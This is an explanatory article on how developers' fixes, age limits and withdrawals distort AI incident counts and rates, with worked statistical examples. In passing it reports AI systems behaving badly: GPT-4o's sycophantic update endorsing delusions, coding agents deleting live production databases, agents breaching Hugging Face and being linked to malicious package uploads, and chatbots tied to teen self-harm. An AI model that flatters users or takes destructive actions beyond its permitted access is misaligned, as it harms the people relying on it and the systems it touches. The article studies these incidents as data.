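# How developers' responses to AI incidents distort incident rates

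## What AI incident databases count and what a rate requires

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, such as a robotaxi injuring a cyclist or a chatbot encouraging a user to hurt himself. Two large public databases collect these events, mostly from the news, and people who follow AI policy use the yearly totals to gauge whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

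The totals are hard to read that way, partly because developers react to incidents. A company whose product hurts someone may patch it, filter its outputs, limit who can use it or withdraw it, so next year's count depends on how the company responded to this year's incidents. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a patient's treatment changes after a relapse, as do software engineers when they repair a program after each crash. Most of the methods for handling it come from those two fields, and applying them to AI requires knowing what the databases count and how a count differs from a rate.

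### Two public records

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide how to handle it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions.

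Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a new entry requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system that contributed to it, actual harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source that supports all of this. Atherton and McGregor stress that the database holds publicly documented allegations, and that its editors do not rule on whether each one is true.

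The other database belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD compiles it almost entirely with software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, write a summary of each and merge those that look alike. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. Each day, this process reduces about 1,000 AI events to about 30 incidents and hazards.

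Both records are growing fast. The AIID's tally rose from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, and the OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which summarises Stanford University's AI Index. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a quarterly review by an AIID editor, lists 108 new entries for November 2025 to January 2026, 109 for the next three months, and 148 for May to July. That makes 365 entries in nine months, though many of them describe older events. By mid-November the newest entry on the AIID's front page was number 1828, slightly above the true total because editors retire the numbers of duplicates.

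In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,533 incidents and hazards, up from about 18,935 three weeks earlier. That is about ten times the AIID's total, partly because the OECD also counts hazards. Its entries for 1 December include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could one day wipe out asset values, a kind of forecast that the AIID's editors would normally reject.

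### Incidents, issues and variants

The AIID has recorded issues separately from incidents since 2022, when *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) distinguished the two. An *incident* is an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. An *issue* is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected. For example, the finding that small alterations to a street sign can fool a vision system is not an incident, according to the paper, because nobody had exploited the weakness.

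A *variant* is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. McGregor and colleagues introduced the term to save labour. In their example, a facial-recognition checkpoint repeatedly misidentifies people. Writing a separate entry for each misidentification would soon overwhelm editors, so they can list the repeats under the first incident.

Filing repeats of an incident as variants of the original is sensible for an archive, but it makes the number of new incidents a poor measure of harm over time. Suppose a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to one person in the first quarter of a year, then to two, four and eight people in the next three quarters. If editors file the repeats as variants, the quarterly counts of new incidents are 1, 0, 0, 0. Anyone using these counts to measure harm would conclude that the developer had fixed the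 fault, even though failures had doubled every quarter.

Editors use judgment in applying the rule. Atherton and McGregor let them open a new entry when combining events would hide different actors, places or institutional responses. The May to July 2026 batch has at least six separate entries for robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, but a single entry for more than 8,000 users whom the automated moderation system at Discord, a chat platform, reportedly banned by mistake. The number of entries for a given amount of harm therefore depends a good deal on the editor.

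The OECD's monitor errs in the opposite direction, by splitting one event into several entries. Its software adds articles to an event for only four days, though news stories often go on for months, and the OECD concedes that later articles are likely to end up as separate events. For example, New Mexico's lawsuit over sexual images allegedly generated by the chatbot Grok got its own entry on 1 December 2026. Under the AIID's rules, a lawsuit over a known event is added to the existing entry as another report. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's data for American cases linking chatbots with suicide or self-harm and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles that described a general pattern, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

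### From a count to a rate

Even with one entry per event, a count mixes several things. Mengesha and colleagues name three: how much people use the systems, how often use leads to harm, and how likely a harm is to come to anyone's notice. Written as an equation,

expected recorded incidents = exposure × hazard × reporting probability.

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could occur, in units such as conversations, miles or user-months. From here on, *hazard* has its statistical meaning, the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure, whereas the OECD uses the word for a kind of event. *Reporting probability* is the chance that an incident is recorded if it happens. Exposure times hazard gives the expected number of incidents, and multiplying that by the reporting probability gives the expected number on record.

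A hypothetical chatbot has 100 million conversations in a year, a hazard of 4 incidents per million conversations and a reporting probability of 5%. On average, it would cause 400 incidents, of which 20 would be recorded. The next year, 40 incidents are recorded. The table shows three possible explanations for the increase.

| | Exposure (conversations) | Hazard (per million) | Incidents | Reporting probability | Recorded |
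|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 million | 4 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Year 2, much more use | 400 million | 2 | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| Year 2, more use and more reporting | 200 million | 2 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Year 2, worse system | 100 million | 8 | 800 | 5% | 40 |

In the first two cases, the count doubles while the hazard halves. In the third, the hazard doubles too. The count is 40 in all three, so the count alone is not enough to tell them apart. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) makes this point about real data. A doubling of reported harms could come from worse systems, better detection, fuller reporting or wider deployment, and each would call for a different policy.

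Turning incident counts into a rate requires dividing them by exposure. The AI Incident Database's editors point to aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Santoro notes that a similar rate can be calculated for self-driving cars, because companies log their miles and American law requires crash reports. For most other AI systems, nobody outside the developer knows the exposure, and it may not be clear what to measure. In a hospital, exposure could mean every model output, every decision in which a clinician saw a recommendation, or every patient visit during which an AI system was running, and the same injuries would give a different rate for each.

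Dividing by use also leaves the rate dependent on the probability that an incident is reported. In the table, the rate in year 1 is 0.2 recorded incidents per million conversations. With much more use it falls to 0.1, which reflects a real halving. With more use and more reporting it is 0.2 again, so the system looks unchanged although it has become twice as safe. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers against presenting AIID counts as comparative safety rates unless they have both a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of what the database misses.

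### What an incident must pass to be recorded

Mengesha and colleagues break the reporting probability into a series of filters. Their example of a harm that rarely passes through them is a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

A harm must meet several conditions before an AI incident database counts it. Somebody has to detect it, and a rejected loan applicant sees only a refusal. Somebody has to attribute it to an AI system, when the cause could as easily be the bank's policy or a clerk's mistake. A record of it has to exist, survive and reach a person willing to report it, and few of the applicants can afford a lawyer. The database has to capture the report, which may have appeared only in a local newspaper. Finally, the report has to fall within the database's scope. A case that meets every other condition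 may fail here, since Atherton and McGregor advise editors to treat a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an issue rather than an incident. When a chatbot says something shocking to an English-speaking user who posts it online, the case meets most of these conditions within hours.

An incident must pass all six filters to be reported, so the probabilities of passing each one multiply. If 60% of the incidents that reach each filter pass it, about 4.7% of all incidents are reported (0.6⁶). If the pass rate at one filter rises to 90%, about 7% are reported, and the count goes up by half without any change in the AI systems.

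Atherton explains that reports about manipulated media around Kosovo's election led to a deliberate search back through the local press, and at least 15 of the 148 AIID entries from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton had run similar searches in other Balkan news sources earlier in the year. These searches improve the archive, but they also raise the share of incidents it captures for one region in one year. Delays in adding incidents make the counts harder still to interpret. A wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, which police allegedly based on a facial-recognition lead, entered the AIID only in the summer of 2026.

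Under the AIID's definition, a near miss counts when something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker who cuts the power to a flailing robot. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, the editors usually leave the event out. A developer who adds an automatic shut-off can therefore keep near misses out of the record even if the underlying fault occurs as often as before.

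The reporting probability is also an average over different kinds of incidents, so it can change when the mix changes. Suppose there are 100 dramatic incidents, half of which are recorded, and 900 quiet ones, 1% of which are recorded. The database then contains 50 + 9 = 59 incidents. If the number of dramatic incidents halves and each kind is still recorded at the same rate, the database contains 25 + 9 = 34. Recorded incidents have fallen by 42%, while actual incidents have fallen by 5%, from 1,000 to 950.

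### Chance, bias and feedback

The equation gives expected counts, and real counts vary around them. The usual model of this variation is the *Poisson process*, which assumes that incidents arrive one at a time, at a given hazard, and that what happened in one stretch of use does not affect the next. The count over a fixed amount of exposure then has a standard deviation equal to the square root of its expected value. If the expected count is 20, the standard deviation is about 4.5, so a system that has not changed can easily produce 16 recorded incidents one year and 24 the next. If each incident has the same independent chance of being recorded, the recorded incidents also form a Poisson process, with a lower rate.

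An *estimator* is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. Dividing the recorded incidents by the exposure, for example, is an estimator of the hazard. An estimator is *biased* if its average, over many imagined repetitions of the same year, differs from the quantity it estimates. With a reporting probability of 5%, this estimator gives on average a twentieth of the true hazard. It can still be used to compare two years if the bias is the same in both, because the bias cancels when one rate is divided by the other. Mengesha and colleagues rely largely on this cancellation in their approach, which examines trends rather than absolute levels.

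The reporting probability cancels out only if it stays constant, and the Poisson model holds only if past incidents don't affect future ones. Developers' responses can violate both conditions. This problem is called *endogeneity*, which means that a supposed cause or condition, here a fix or a restriction, itself depends on past outcomes. Similarly, if a doctor gives the strongest drug to the sickest patients, a simple comparison can make the drug look harmful.

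One entry records a self-driving bus trial that the Japanese city of Toyooka began on 9 November 2026. At 11:31 that morning the bus swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall, injuring no one, and the city suspended the service until it could establish the cause. The incident therefore ended the exposure. Any trial that runs until its first collision has a count of one, however safe the bus is, and only the distance driven before the collision differs.

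The Toyooka incident reduced exposure. A patch would have changed the hazard, and publicity about a crash may change the probability that the next one is reported. The equation treats hazard, exposure and reporting probability as given in advance, and the record as their result. What do counts, rates and before-and-after comparisons mean when recorded incidents change the hazard, the exposure or the reporting?

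## How a developer's response changes the count

A recorded incident can change later counts. An AI system harms someone, somebody reports it, and press coverage, a lawsuit or a regulator puts pressure on the developer. The developer responds by changing the system, people keep using it, and it may or may not cause another incident.

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread complaints that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company monitored user feedback over the weekend and late on Sunday changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday the company began restoring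 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, responded in stages over more than a year. In October 2024, the family of a 14-year-old user who had died by suicide sued the company. It introduced measures against sexual conversations with minors the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. More families sued over the following year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), and on 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s.

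Regulators often learn of incidents late. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that although several jurisdictions have reporting rules, the public learned of recent break-ins by AI agents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the breached companies and the AI firms themselves. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent investigation.

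The hypothetical chatbot causes 400 incidents a year, of which 20 are recorded. Those 20 affect next year's figures only if someone reacts to them. The developer's reaction can change the exposure, the hazard or the reporting probability. It can also change who uses the chatbot, which alters the average hazard, or send people to a different product, whose incidents are recorded under another name.

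### Changes to the system

When a patch, new filter or retraining works, it lowers the hazard, and the count falls in proportion. If the hypothetical developer halves the hazard, the chatbot causes 200 incidents, 10 of which are recorded. This is the only channel in which a falling count means that the system has become safer to use, which is how most readers interpret any fall.

Even here, the comparison depends on the starting point. OpenAI traced the sycophancy to its own update, which added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The company believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Restoring the earlier version therefore undid a recent deterioration and returned users to the model they had in mid-April.

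Suppose that sycophancy normally caused one incident a day, but caused five a day from 25 to 27 April and three a day on 28 and 29 April, while the new system prompt was in place and the rollback was under way. April's total would be 25 + 15 + 6 = 46, and May's would be 31. May's total would be about a third lower than April's but the same as March's, because people were using the same model in March and May.

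OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. A yearly count of "GPT-4o incidents" would combine incidents from all of these versions. The company also admitted that it had not proactively announced the April update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had given too little detail. Outsiders know when the hazard rose and fell because OpenAI published the dates after a public embarrassment.

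Developers' fixes sometimes fail. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it kept producing offensive posts despite several attempts to repair it. Waymo's robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it. A failed fix leaves the hazard unchanged, so any later change in the incident count must have another cause.

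Other fixes replace one fault with another. Google's Gemini chatbot at one point generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Richards, Benn and Zilka suggest in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that this may have been an overcorrection for biased outputs. In such a case, complaints about the original bias could fall while complaints about historical inaccuracies rose. Whether the total rose or fell would depend on whether the person counting treated the two as the same problem.

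It can also be hard to tell when a fix took effect. The AI Incident Database's *Software developers* page lists an incident dated 13 July 2026 in which an engineer, Bruno Lemos, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to generate data for testing. The model's agent ran the tests and then a clean-up command, which emptied the users table in his live database because the project's settings listed that database's address as the one for tests. OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards. The database's summary doesn't date the safeguards, so a researcher could not tell from it which deletions happened before them and which happened after.

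### Changes to how much people use it

Withdrawing a feature, setting an age limit or capping daily use reduces exposure, so the count falls even if each hour of use is as dangerous as before.

Character.AI used all three. Fortune (2025) reported that the company first limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, and planned to lower that limit further and remove open-ended chat for them by 25 November 2025. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, gives the same date. The company also promised teenagers other things to do with its characters, such as making videos, stories and streams.

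The effect of a cap depends on a few heavy users. When four teenagers chat for an hour a day and a fifth chats for six, a two-hour cap affects only the fifth but cuts the group's total from ten hours to six. If the hazard per hour stays the same, incidents and the rate per user both fall by 40%, while the rate per hour does not change. If long sessions are more dangerous per hour than short ones, the rate per hour falls too, because the cap removes the later hours.

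Once the company removes the feature, the group's exposure and its incident count both fall nearly to zero, whether or not the hazard has changed. If Character.AI improved its models in 2026, we could not tell from incidents among teenagers in open-ended chat, because the only teenagers still chatting would be those who had got past the age check.

Organisations other than the developer can also reduce exposure. In May 2026 somebody flooded RubyGems, a registry of downloadable software, with malicious packages, and researchers linked the campaign to OpenAI agents. OpenAI confirmed that the agents had used the platform, but it had not verified the claims about malicious uploads. RubyGems removed more than 500 packages and suspended new registrations for four days. The suspension blocked attacks that depended on new accounts, regardless of whether OpenAI changed anything.

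### Changes to who uses it

Restrictions usually target users whom the developer believes to be at higher risk rather than a random sample, so they can change the incident rate far more than they change the number of users.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million monthly users. For 95 million of them, the hazard is 1 incident per million users a month. For the other 5 million, perhaps children or people in a mental health crisis, it is 20. The larger group has 95 incidents a month and the smaller has 100, for a total of 195, or 1.95 per million users. If the company shuts out the 5 million, it is left with 95 incidents among 95 million users, or 1 per million. The rate has fallen by 49% (0.95 ÷ 1.95), although the chatbot is just as dangerous as before for everyone who still uses it. Shutting out 5 million users at random would have cut the count by 5% and left the rate unchanged.

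The calculation assumes that the company can identify the high-risk group. Character.AI's chief executive said in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* that the service has about 20 million monthly users and that fewer than 10% of them say they are under 18. Users enter their own ages, so the true share of minors could be higher. The company planned to estimate ages from users' conversations and linked social media accounts, but Bloomberg Government found that the age checks had already raised doubts.

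If the age check in the example caught only half of the 5 million, the remaining 2.5 million would have 50 incidents a month. The total would be 145 incidents among 97.5 million users, or 1.49 per million. The rate would fall by only 24%, so the same policy would look half as effective. A researcher who saw only the rate could not tell whether the age check had missed people or the group had been less vulnerable to begin with.

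Changes in the mix of users can also make a system look worse. Suppose the company adds a filter that does nothing for the high-risk group but annoys 20 million ordinary users into leaving. Nobody's risk has changed, and there are now 175 incidents among the remaining 80 million users. The count has dropped by 10%, but the rate has risen by 12% to 2.19 per million.

### Changes to what people report

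A developer that announces a fix also tells the public that there was a fault. People who had shrugged off a strange answer may now recognise it as a fault, and journalists may look for more examples. Drug regulators call this *stimulated reporting*, a rise in reports of side effects caused by public warnings, lawsuits or campaigns by patient groups.

MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, studied a case in New Zealand, where the government's drug-buying agency moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine in 2017. In the five months before any press coverage, the national monitoring centre received an average of 6 reports of adverse reactions a month. Newspaper articles in early 2018 brought a modest rise. Then, between September and November, the country's most-watched news programme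 ran four items about patients who blamed the new tablets for symptoms such as suicidal thoughts.

Reports averaged 79 a month from September to December, about 13 times the original level. Of the 341 reports between August 2018 and March 2019, 317 came in those four months. The other four months had 24 reports, an average of 6 a month again. According to one of the television items, more than 200 people had already reported reactions, so the count itself had become news that could prompt more reports.

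MacKrill and colleagues interpret the surge mainly as a *nocebo effect*, in which people who expect side effects notice more symptoms and blame the drug for ordinary ones. Some patients may therefore have felt worse because of the coverage, a real harm that the tablets did not cause. The study did not directly measure how many patients were ill, so it cannot separate new symptoms from a greater willingness to report old ones.

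Something similar happened with the French thyroid drug Levothyrox. Its manufacturer changed the formula in 2017 amid wide media coverage. Patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects, 42% of all those reported in France that year, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*. Researchers who looked for a pharmacological explanation found none.

Such surges don't follow every warning. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined US Food and Drug Administration safety alerts for 43 drugs with enough earlier data. It compared the change in reports after each real alert with the change after a sham alert, an arbitrary date five quarters earlier. Reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones, and rose by half or more after 7 of each. A few drugs did show sharp jumps, but the typical alert made no visible difference. Most of the researchers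 worked for AdverseEvents, a company that analyses this kind of data, but the sham dates are a sensible control. Analysts can't assume that publicity multiplies reports by a standard factor, so they need to check each case.

The evidence for AI is less clear than the New Zealand study, but there is a hint in the AI Incident Database, where editors number incidents roughly in order of entry. The deletion of Lemos's database in July 2026 is number 1672. Number 1673 is an outage on 20 May, nearly eight weeks earlier, that a developer blamed on a coding agent running Google's Gemini 3.5. We would expect this order if the July case had led people to look for similar events, but an ordinary delay would also produce it.

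An announced fix can also reduce reporting by making the story seem finished. One prolific contributor to the database told Richards and colleagues that he or she stopped looking for more articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out. If a fault recurs after the developer says it fixed the problem, a newspaper editor may see the repeat as old news, and the database's editors may file it as a variant of the first incident.

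These effects can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical chatbot halves the hazard, and the publicity raises the reporting probability from 5% to 15%. The chatbot now causes 200 incidents instead of 400, but the number recorded rises from 20 to 30. Now suppose instead that the fix does nothing, but the press loses interest and the reporting probability drops to 2%. The chatbot still causes 400 incidents but only 8 are recorded, so the fix appears to have cut incidents by 60%.

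### Movement to other products

People who lose access to one product may use another in the same way. The first product's count then falls, but some or all of the harm continues elsewhere. In the earlier example, suppose the company has a rival with the same number and mix of users, and all 5 million high-risk users move to it and face the same hazard there.

| | Monthly users | Incidents a month | Rate per million users |
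|---|---|---|---|
| Company, before | 100 million | 195 | 1.95 |
| Rival, before | 100 million | 195 | 1.95 |
| Company, after | 95 million | 95 | 1.00 |
| Rival, after | 105 million | 295 | 2.81 |
| Both, before and after | 200 million | 390 | 1.95 |

The company's rate falls by 49% and the rival's rises by 44%, although neither has changed its system and the total is still 390 incidents. In a ranking of the two, the company that passed its riskiest users to the other would rank as safer. In practice, some users would give up chatbots, so the restriction would prevent some harm. Others might move to a product with weaker safeguards, which would raise the total.

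There is little evidence on how often this happens with AI. Xiao and colleagues note that companies do not have to explain a decision to discontinue a feature or keep to it, and that similar functions sometimes reappear in a modified form. Character.AI replaced teenage chat with other activities involving the same characters, so an incident in one of those activities would involve a different feature of the same product. No published count seems to cover any of its teenage users who moved to other companies' chatbots.

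With coding agents, at least, switching to a competitor's product would clearly not have taken people out of danger, because they could have run into much the same fault there. On 28 July 2026, fifteen days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol emptied Lemos's table, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reset another developer's live database while repairing a personal project. The agent had given a migration tool the live database's address instead of a disposable copy's, and the tool deleted all 22 tables. The developer, who had granted the agent access to the live system, recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

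### How often developers respond

How much this distorts the record depends on how often developers respond to incidents and whether outsiders can see the responses. Richards and colleagues examined the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AI Incident Database held on 10 March 2025. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response. The database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* describes a response as a public official statement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for the system, typically with an account of what happened, why, and what they will do about it.

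The editors had tagged 163 reports (3.4%), which belonged to 48 incidents (5%). Richards and colleagues read all 638 reports on those incidents and concluded that only 5 of the 163 tagged reports met the definition. Most of the others described reactions from victims, parents or legislators, or quoted company spokespeople who were answering journalists and often blamed a supplier or the user. The five included Microsoft's blog post about Tay and Google's statement about Gemini's pictures. In all five, the company said it intended to improve but didn't explain what it would do differently.

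The tags record statements, and a company that quietly patches its product gets no tag, so neither the 5% nor the 0.5% figure shows how often developers change their systems after an incident. Richards and colleagues also warn that their results do not represent AI harms in general, because the database depends on English-language news and a few busy contributors. They found that one organisation had both built and run the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Such organisations are in the best position to fix a fault quickly, so they may have made many repairs without announcing them.

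Xiao and colleagues come closer to counting changes. They used GPT-4 Turbo to read the summaries and linked articles for 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a third public collection, which volunteers maintain. The developer or another party changed the system's design in 112 cases, removed content or recalled a product in 121, and discontinued a product or feature in 47. An incident can fall into more than one category, so the share with at least one such change is between 11% (121 cases, if the categories overlap completely) and 26% (280 cases, if they don't overlap). The model agreed with human coders on 87% of a sample of action labels, which makes the smallest category especially uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that their data omit changes companies never disclosed.

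In *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues report a much higher figure. They found some mitigating action in about 6,900 of 9,705 news articles on AI incidents, or 71%. They count articles, so a famous incident counts many times, and their list of actions includes lawsuits, fines and even a company's denial of wrongdoing. Few of these actions change a system directly, so the 71% is a better guide to how often some response follows an incident than to how often the hazard changes.

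Companies seldom report AI incidents themselves. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' mandatory filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and only 1% led to a revised filing that mentioned the incident. Researchers therefore depend on outsiders to report incidents and on companies to voluntarily disclose repairs.

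GovAI recommends that governments require developers to write plans for fixing reported failures and then check that the developers carry them out. If the plans were published with completion dates, researchers would know when a system changed, which they now often have to guess from a press statement.

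## Incidents divided by exposure when incidents trigger changes

Public databases lack complete lists of incidents, exact measures of use and the dates of all fixes. Even if a developer published all of these, incidents divided by exposure would be ambiguous, because the hazard would have changed during the period measured.

A hypothetical coding agent starts with a hazard of 2 incidents a month. People use it equally every month, so exposure can be measured in months. After each incident, the developer immediately ships a fix that removes a fifth of the remaining hazard. The hazard is 1.6 after one incident, 1.28 after two, and 2 × 0.8ⁿ after n.

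Medical statisticians call this pattern event-dependence. Pénichoux, Moreau and Latouche (2015), in *Simulating recurrent events that mimic actual data*, describe the same model, in which each event multiplies the hazard of the next by a constant. In patients, the cause may be immunity, a weakened body or a treatment given after each event. The researchers classified 92 studies that simulated recurrent events, usually to check a statistical method, and only 14 included event-dependence.

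While the hazard stays at h, the average wait for the next incident is 1/h. Adding these average waits gives the average date of each incident.

| Incidents so far | Hazard (per month) | Average wait for the next (months) | Average date of the next (months from launch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
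| 5 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 2.4 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 3.0 | 12.9 |

The eighth incident happens at 9.9 months on average and the ninth at 12.9, so a typical first year has eight. The average number of first-year incidents over all possible sequences is slightly higher, at 8.5.

### Three rates

In a year with eight incidents, the *realised rate* is 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 a month. This is incidents divided by exposure, including the effects of every response by the developer, and it measures how much harm came from a given amount of use. An insurer paying the year's claims would want this rate.

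The *current-version rate* is the hazard of the system after the latest change, here 0.34. A company deciding whether to adopt the agent now needs this figure, since nobody will be using the earlier versions.

The *no-response rate* is the hazard the agent would have had if the developer had changed nothing, which is still 2. It matters for judging whether the agent was safe to release, or how much the fixes achieved. Without the fixes, the year would have had 24 incidents on average, so they prevented about 15.

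The figure of 0.67 equals the realised rate, but it is twice the current-version rate and a third of the no-response rate. Whether it is biased, and in which direction, depends on which rate it is meant to estimate.

Fitting a trend doesn't avoid the choice. A common method, the log-linear fit, assumes that the hazard changes by a constant percentage each month. Fitted to eight incidents at the average dates in the table, the curve starts at 1.5 incidents a month, falls by about 15% a month and ends the year at 0.22. It is too low at both ends, where the true hazards are 2 and 0.34. Extended through the second year, the curve predicts 1.2 incidents, but the agent would have 2.9 on average.

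The agent's hazard falls by 20% at each incident and stays the same in months without one, so the fitted 15% also wrongly implies steady improvement over time. As incidents become rarer, so do fixes, and the decline slows. Software engineers have models in which the decline depends on repairs rather than elapsed time.

### Responses that change only the exposure

Sometimes a developer responds to an incident by limiting use without changing the system. If the hazard per unit of use stays the same and someone measures the use, incidents divided by exposure still works as an estimate of that hazard. The proof uses a *martingale*, a running total whose expected next change is always zero, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

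Let N be the number of incidents so far, X the exposure so far and h the constant hazard. Consider the quantity

M = N − hX,

which is the number of incidents minus the number we would expect from that much use. At any moment the developer looks at the history and decides how much use to allow next, say an extra amount x. The expected number of new incidents is then hx. N rises by hx on average and hX rises by exactly hx, so the expected change in M is zero. This holds however the developer made the decision, just as no betting system that reacts to wins and losses can make a fair game profitable.

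M starts at zero, so its average stays at zero, and average incidents equal h times average exposure. Dividing M by X gives

N/X − h = M/X.

The left side is the error of the estimate. M typically grows only as fast as the square root of the exposure, so the error shrinks as use accumulates. The error is typically about 20% of the hazard after 25 incidents and about 10% after 100. Statisticians call an estimator *consistent* if its error shrinks toward zero as data accumulate. Odd Aalen brought the argument into medical statistics in his 1975 doctoral thesis, as Aalen, Andersen and colleagues (2010) recount in *History of applications of martingales in survival analysis*.

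The argument holds only if the developer decides what use to allow before seeing what happens during that use. A company would violate this condition if it removed the miles around each crash from its log as unrepresentative. The hazard must also stay the same for the use that remains. If a restriction changes the mix of users, the calculation works only within each group of users.

Consistency also requires exposure to keep growing. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, study experiments in which each result influences what the experimenter samples next. They give an example in which the average amount of data grows without limit but the estimate does not converge to the true value. Similarly, suppose an operator runs a set of robotaxi trials with a hazard of 0.1 collisions a month, cancels after one month any trial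 that has had a collision, and runs the others indefinitely. Average exposure keeps rising because of the surviving trials, but about one trial in ten is cancelled, and its estimate stays at least ten times too high.

With limited data, the ratio is usually biased even when the conditions hold. Suppose a chatbot has a hazard of 1 incident per million conversations and handles a million in its first month. If there are no incidents, the company allows another million in the second month, otherwise only 250,000.

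| First month | Chance | Total conversations | Average rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incidents | 37% | 2 million | 0.50 |
| One or more | 63% | 1.25 million | 1.47 |

The average of the two rates, weighted by their probabilities, is 1.11, so the estimate is 11% too high on average. This happens because the company cuts use after early bad luck, which leaves less later use to dilute it than there is to dilute early good luck.

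It follows from the martingale result that the bias equals minus the covariance between the estimate and the amount of data, divided by the average amount of data, as Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) show in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* When high estimates go with low exposure, the covariance is negative and the bias is positive. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, found that clinical trials that give more patients to treatments that look promising early on understate how good each treatment is on average. Similarly, if the market moves users towards AI products with clean records, measured incident rates would make each product look less safe than it is.

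A researcher with records from many similar deployments should divide total incidents by total exposure, because averaging the separate rates would keep the bias. In the chatbot example, the average number of incidents is 1.53 and the average exposure is 1.53 million conversations, which gives exactly 1 incident per million conversations.

### Responses that change the hazard

When the developer changes the system, the same reasoning applies to each version separately. If version 1 has hazard h₁ and exposure X₁, version 2 has h₂ and X₂, and so on, the expected number of incidents is h₁X₁ + h₂X₂ + …. Dividing by total exposure gives an average of the hazards, weighted by how much people used each version. More data makes the estimate of this average more precise, but the average can still differ from the current version's hazard.

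The share of use each version gets can affect the overall incident rate more than the versions' hazards do. Suppose version A of a chatbot has 4 incidents per million conversations and version B has 1. If people have 10 million conversations with A and 90 million with B, there are 40 + 90 = 130 incidents, or 1.3 per million. If they have 90 million with A and 10 million with B, there are 360 + 10 = 370 incidents, or 3.7 per million. The overall rate nearly triples although neither version has changed. It will therefore be low for a product that grows quickly after its early fixes and high for one that people abandon before the fixes arrive.

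If the dates of the fixes are public, researchers can calculate a rate for each version, but this helps only to a limited extent. In the coding-agent example, every incident prompts a fix that ends the version, so each retired version has exactly one incident and the current version has none. The current version's estimated rate is therefore zero, although its hazard is 0.34. By the end of a typical year it has run for only 2.1 months, and even a version with a hazard of 1.4 would have about a 5% chance of running that long without an incident.

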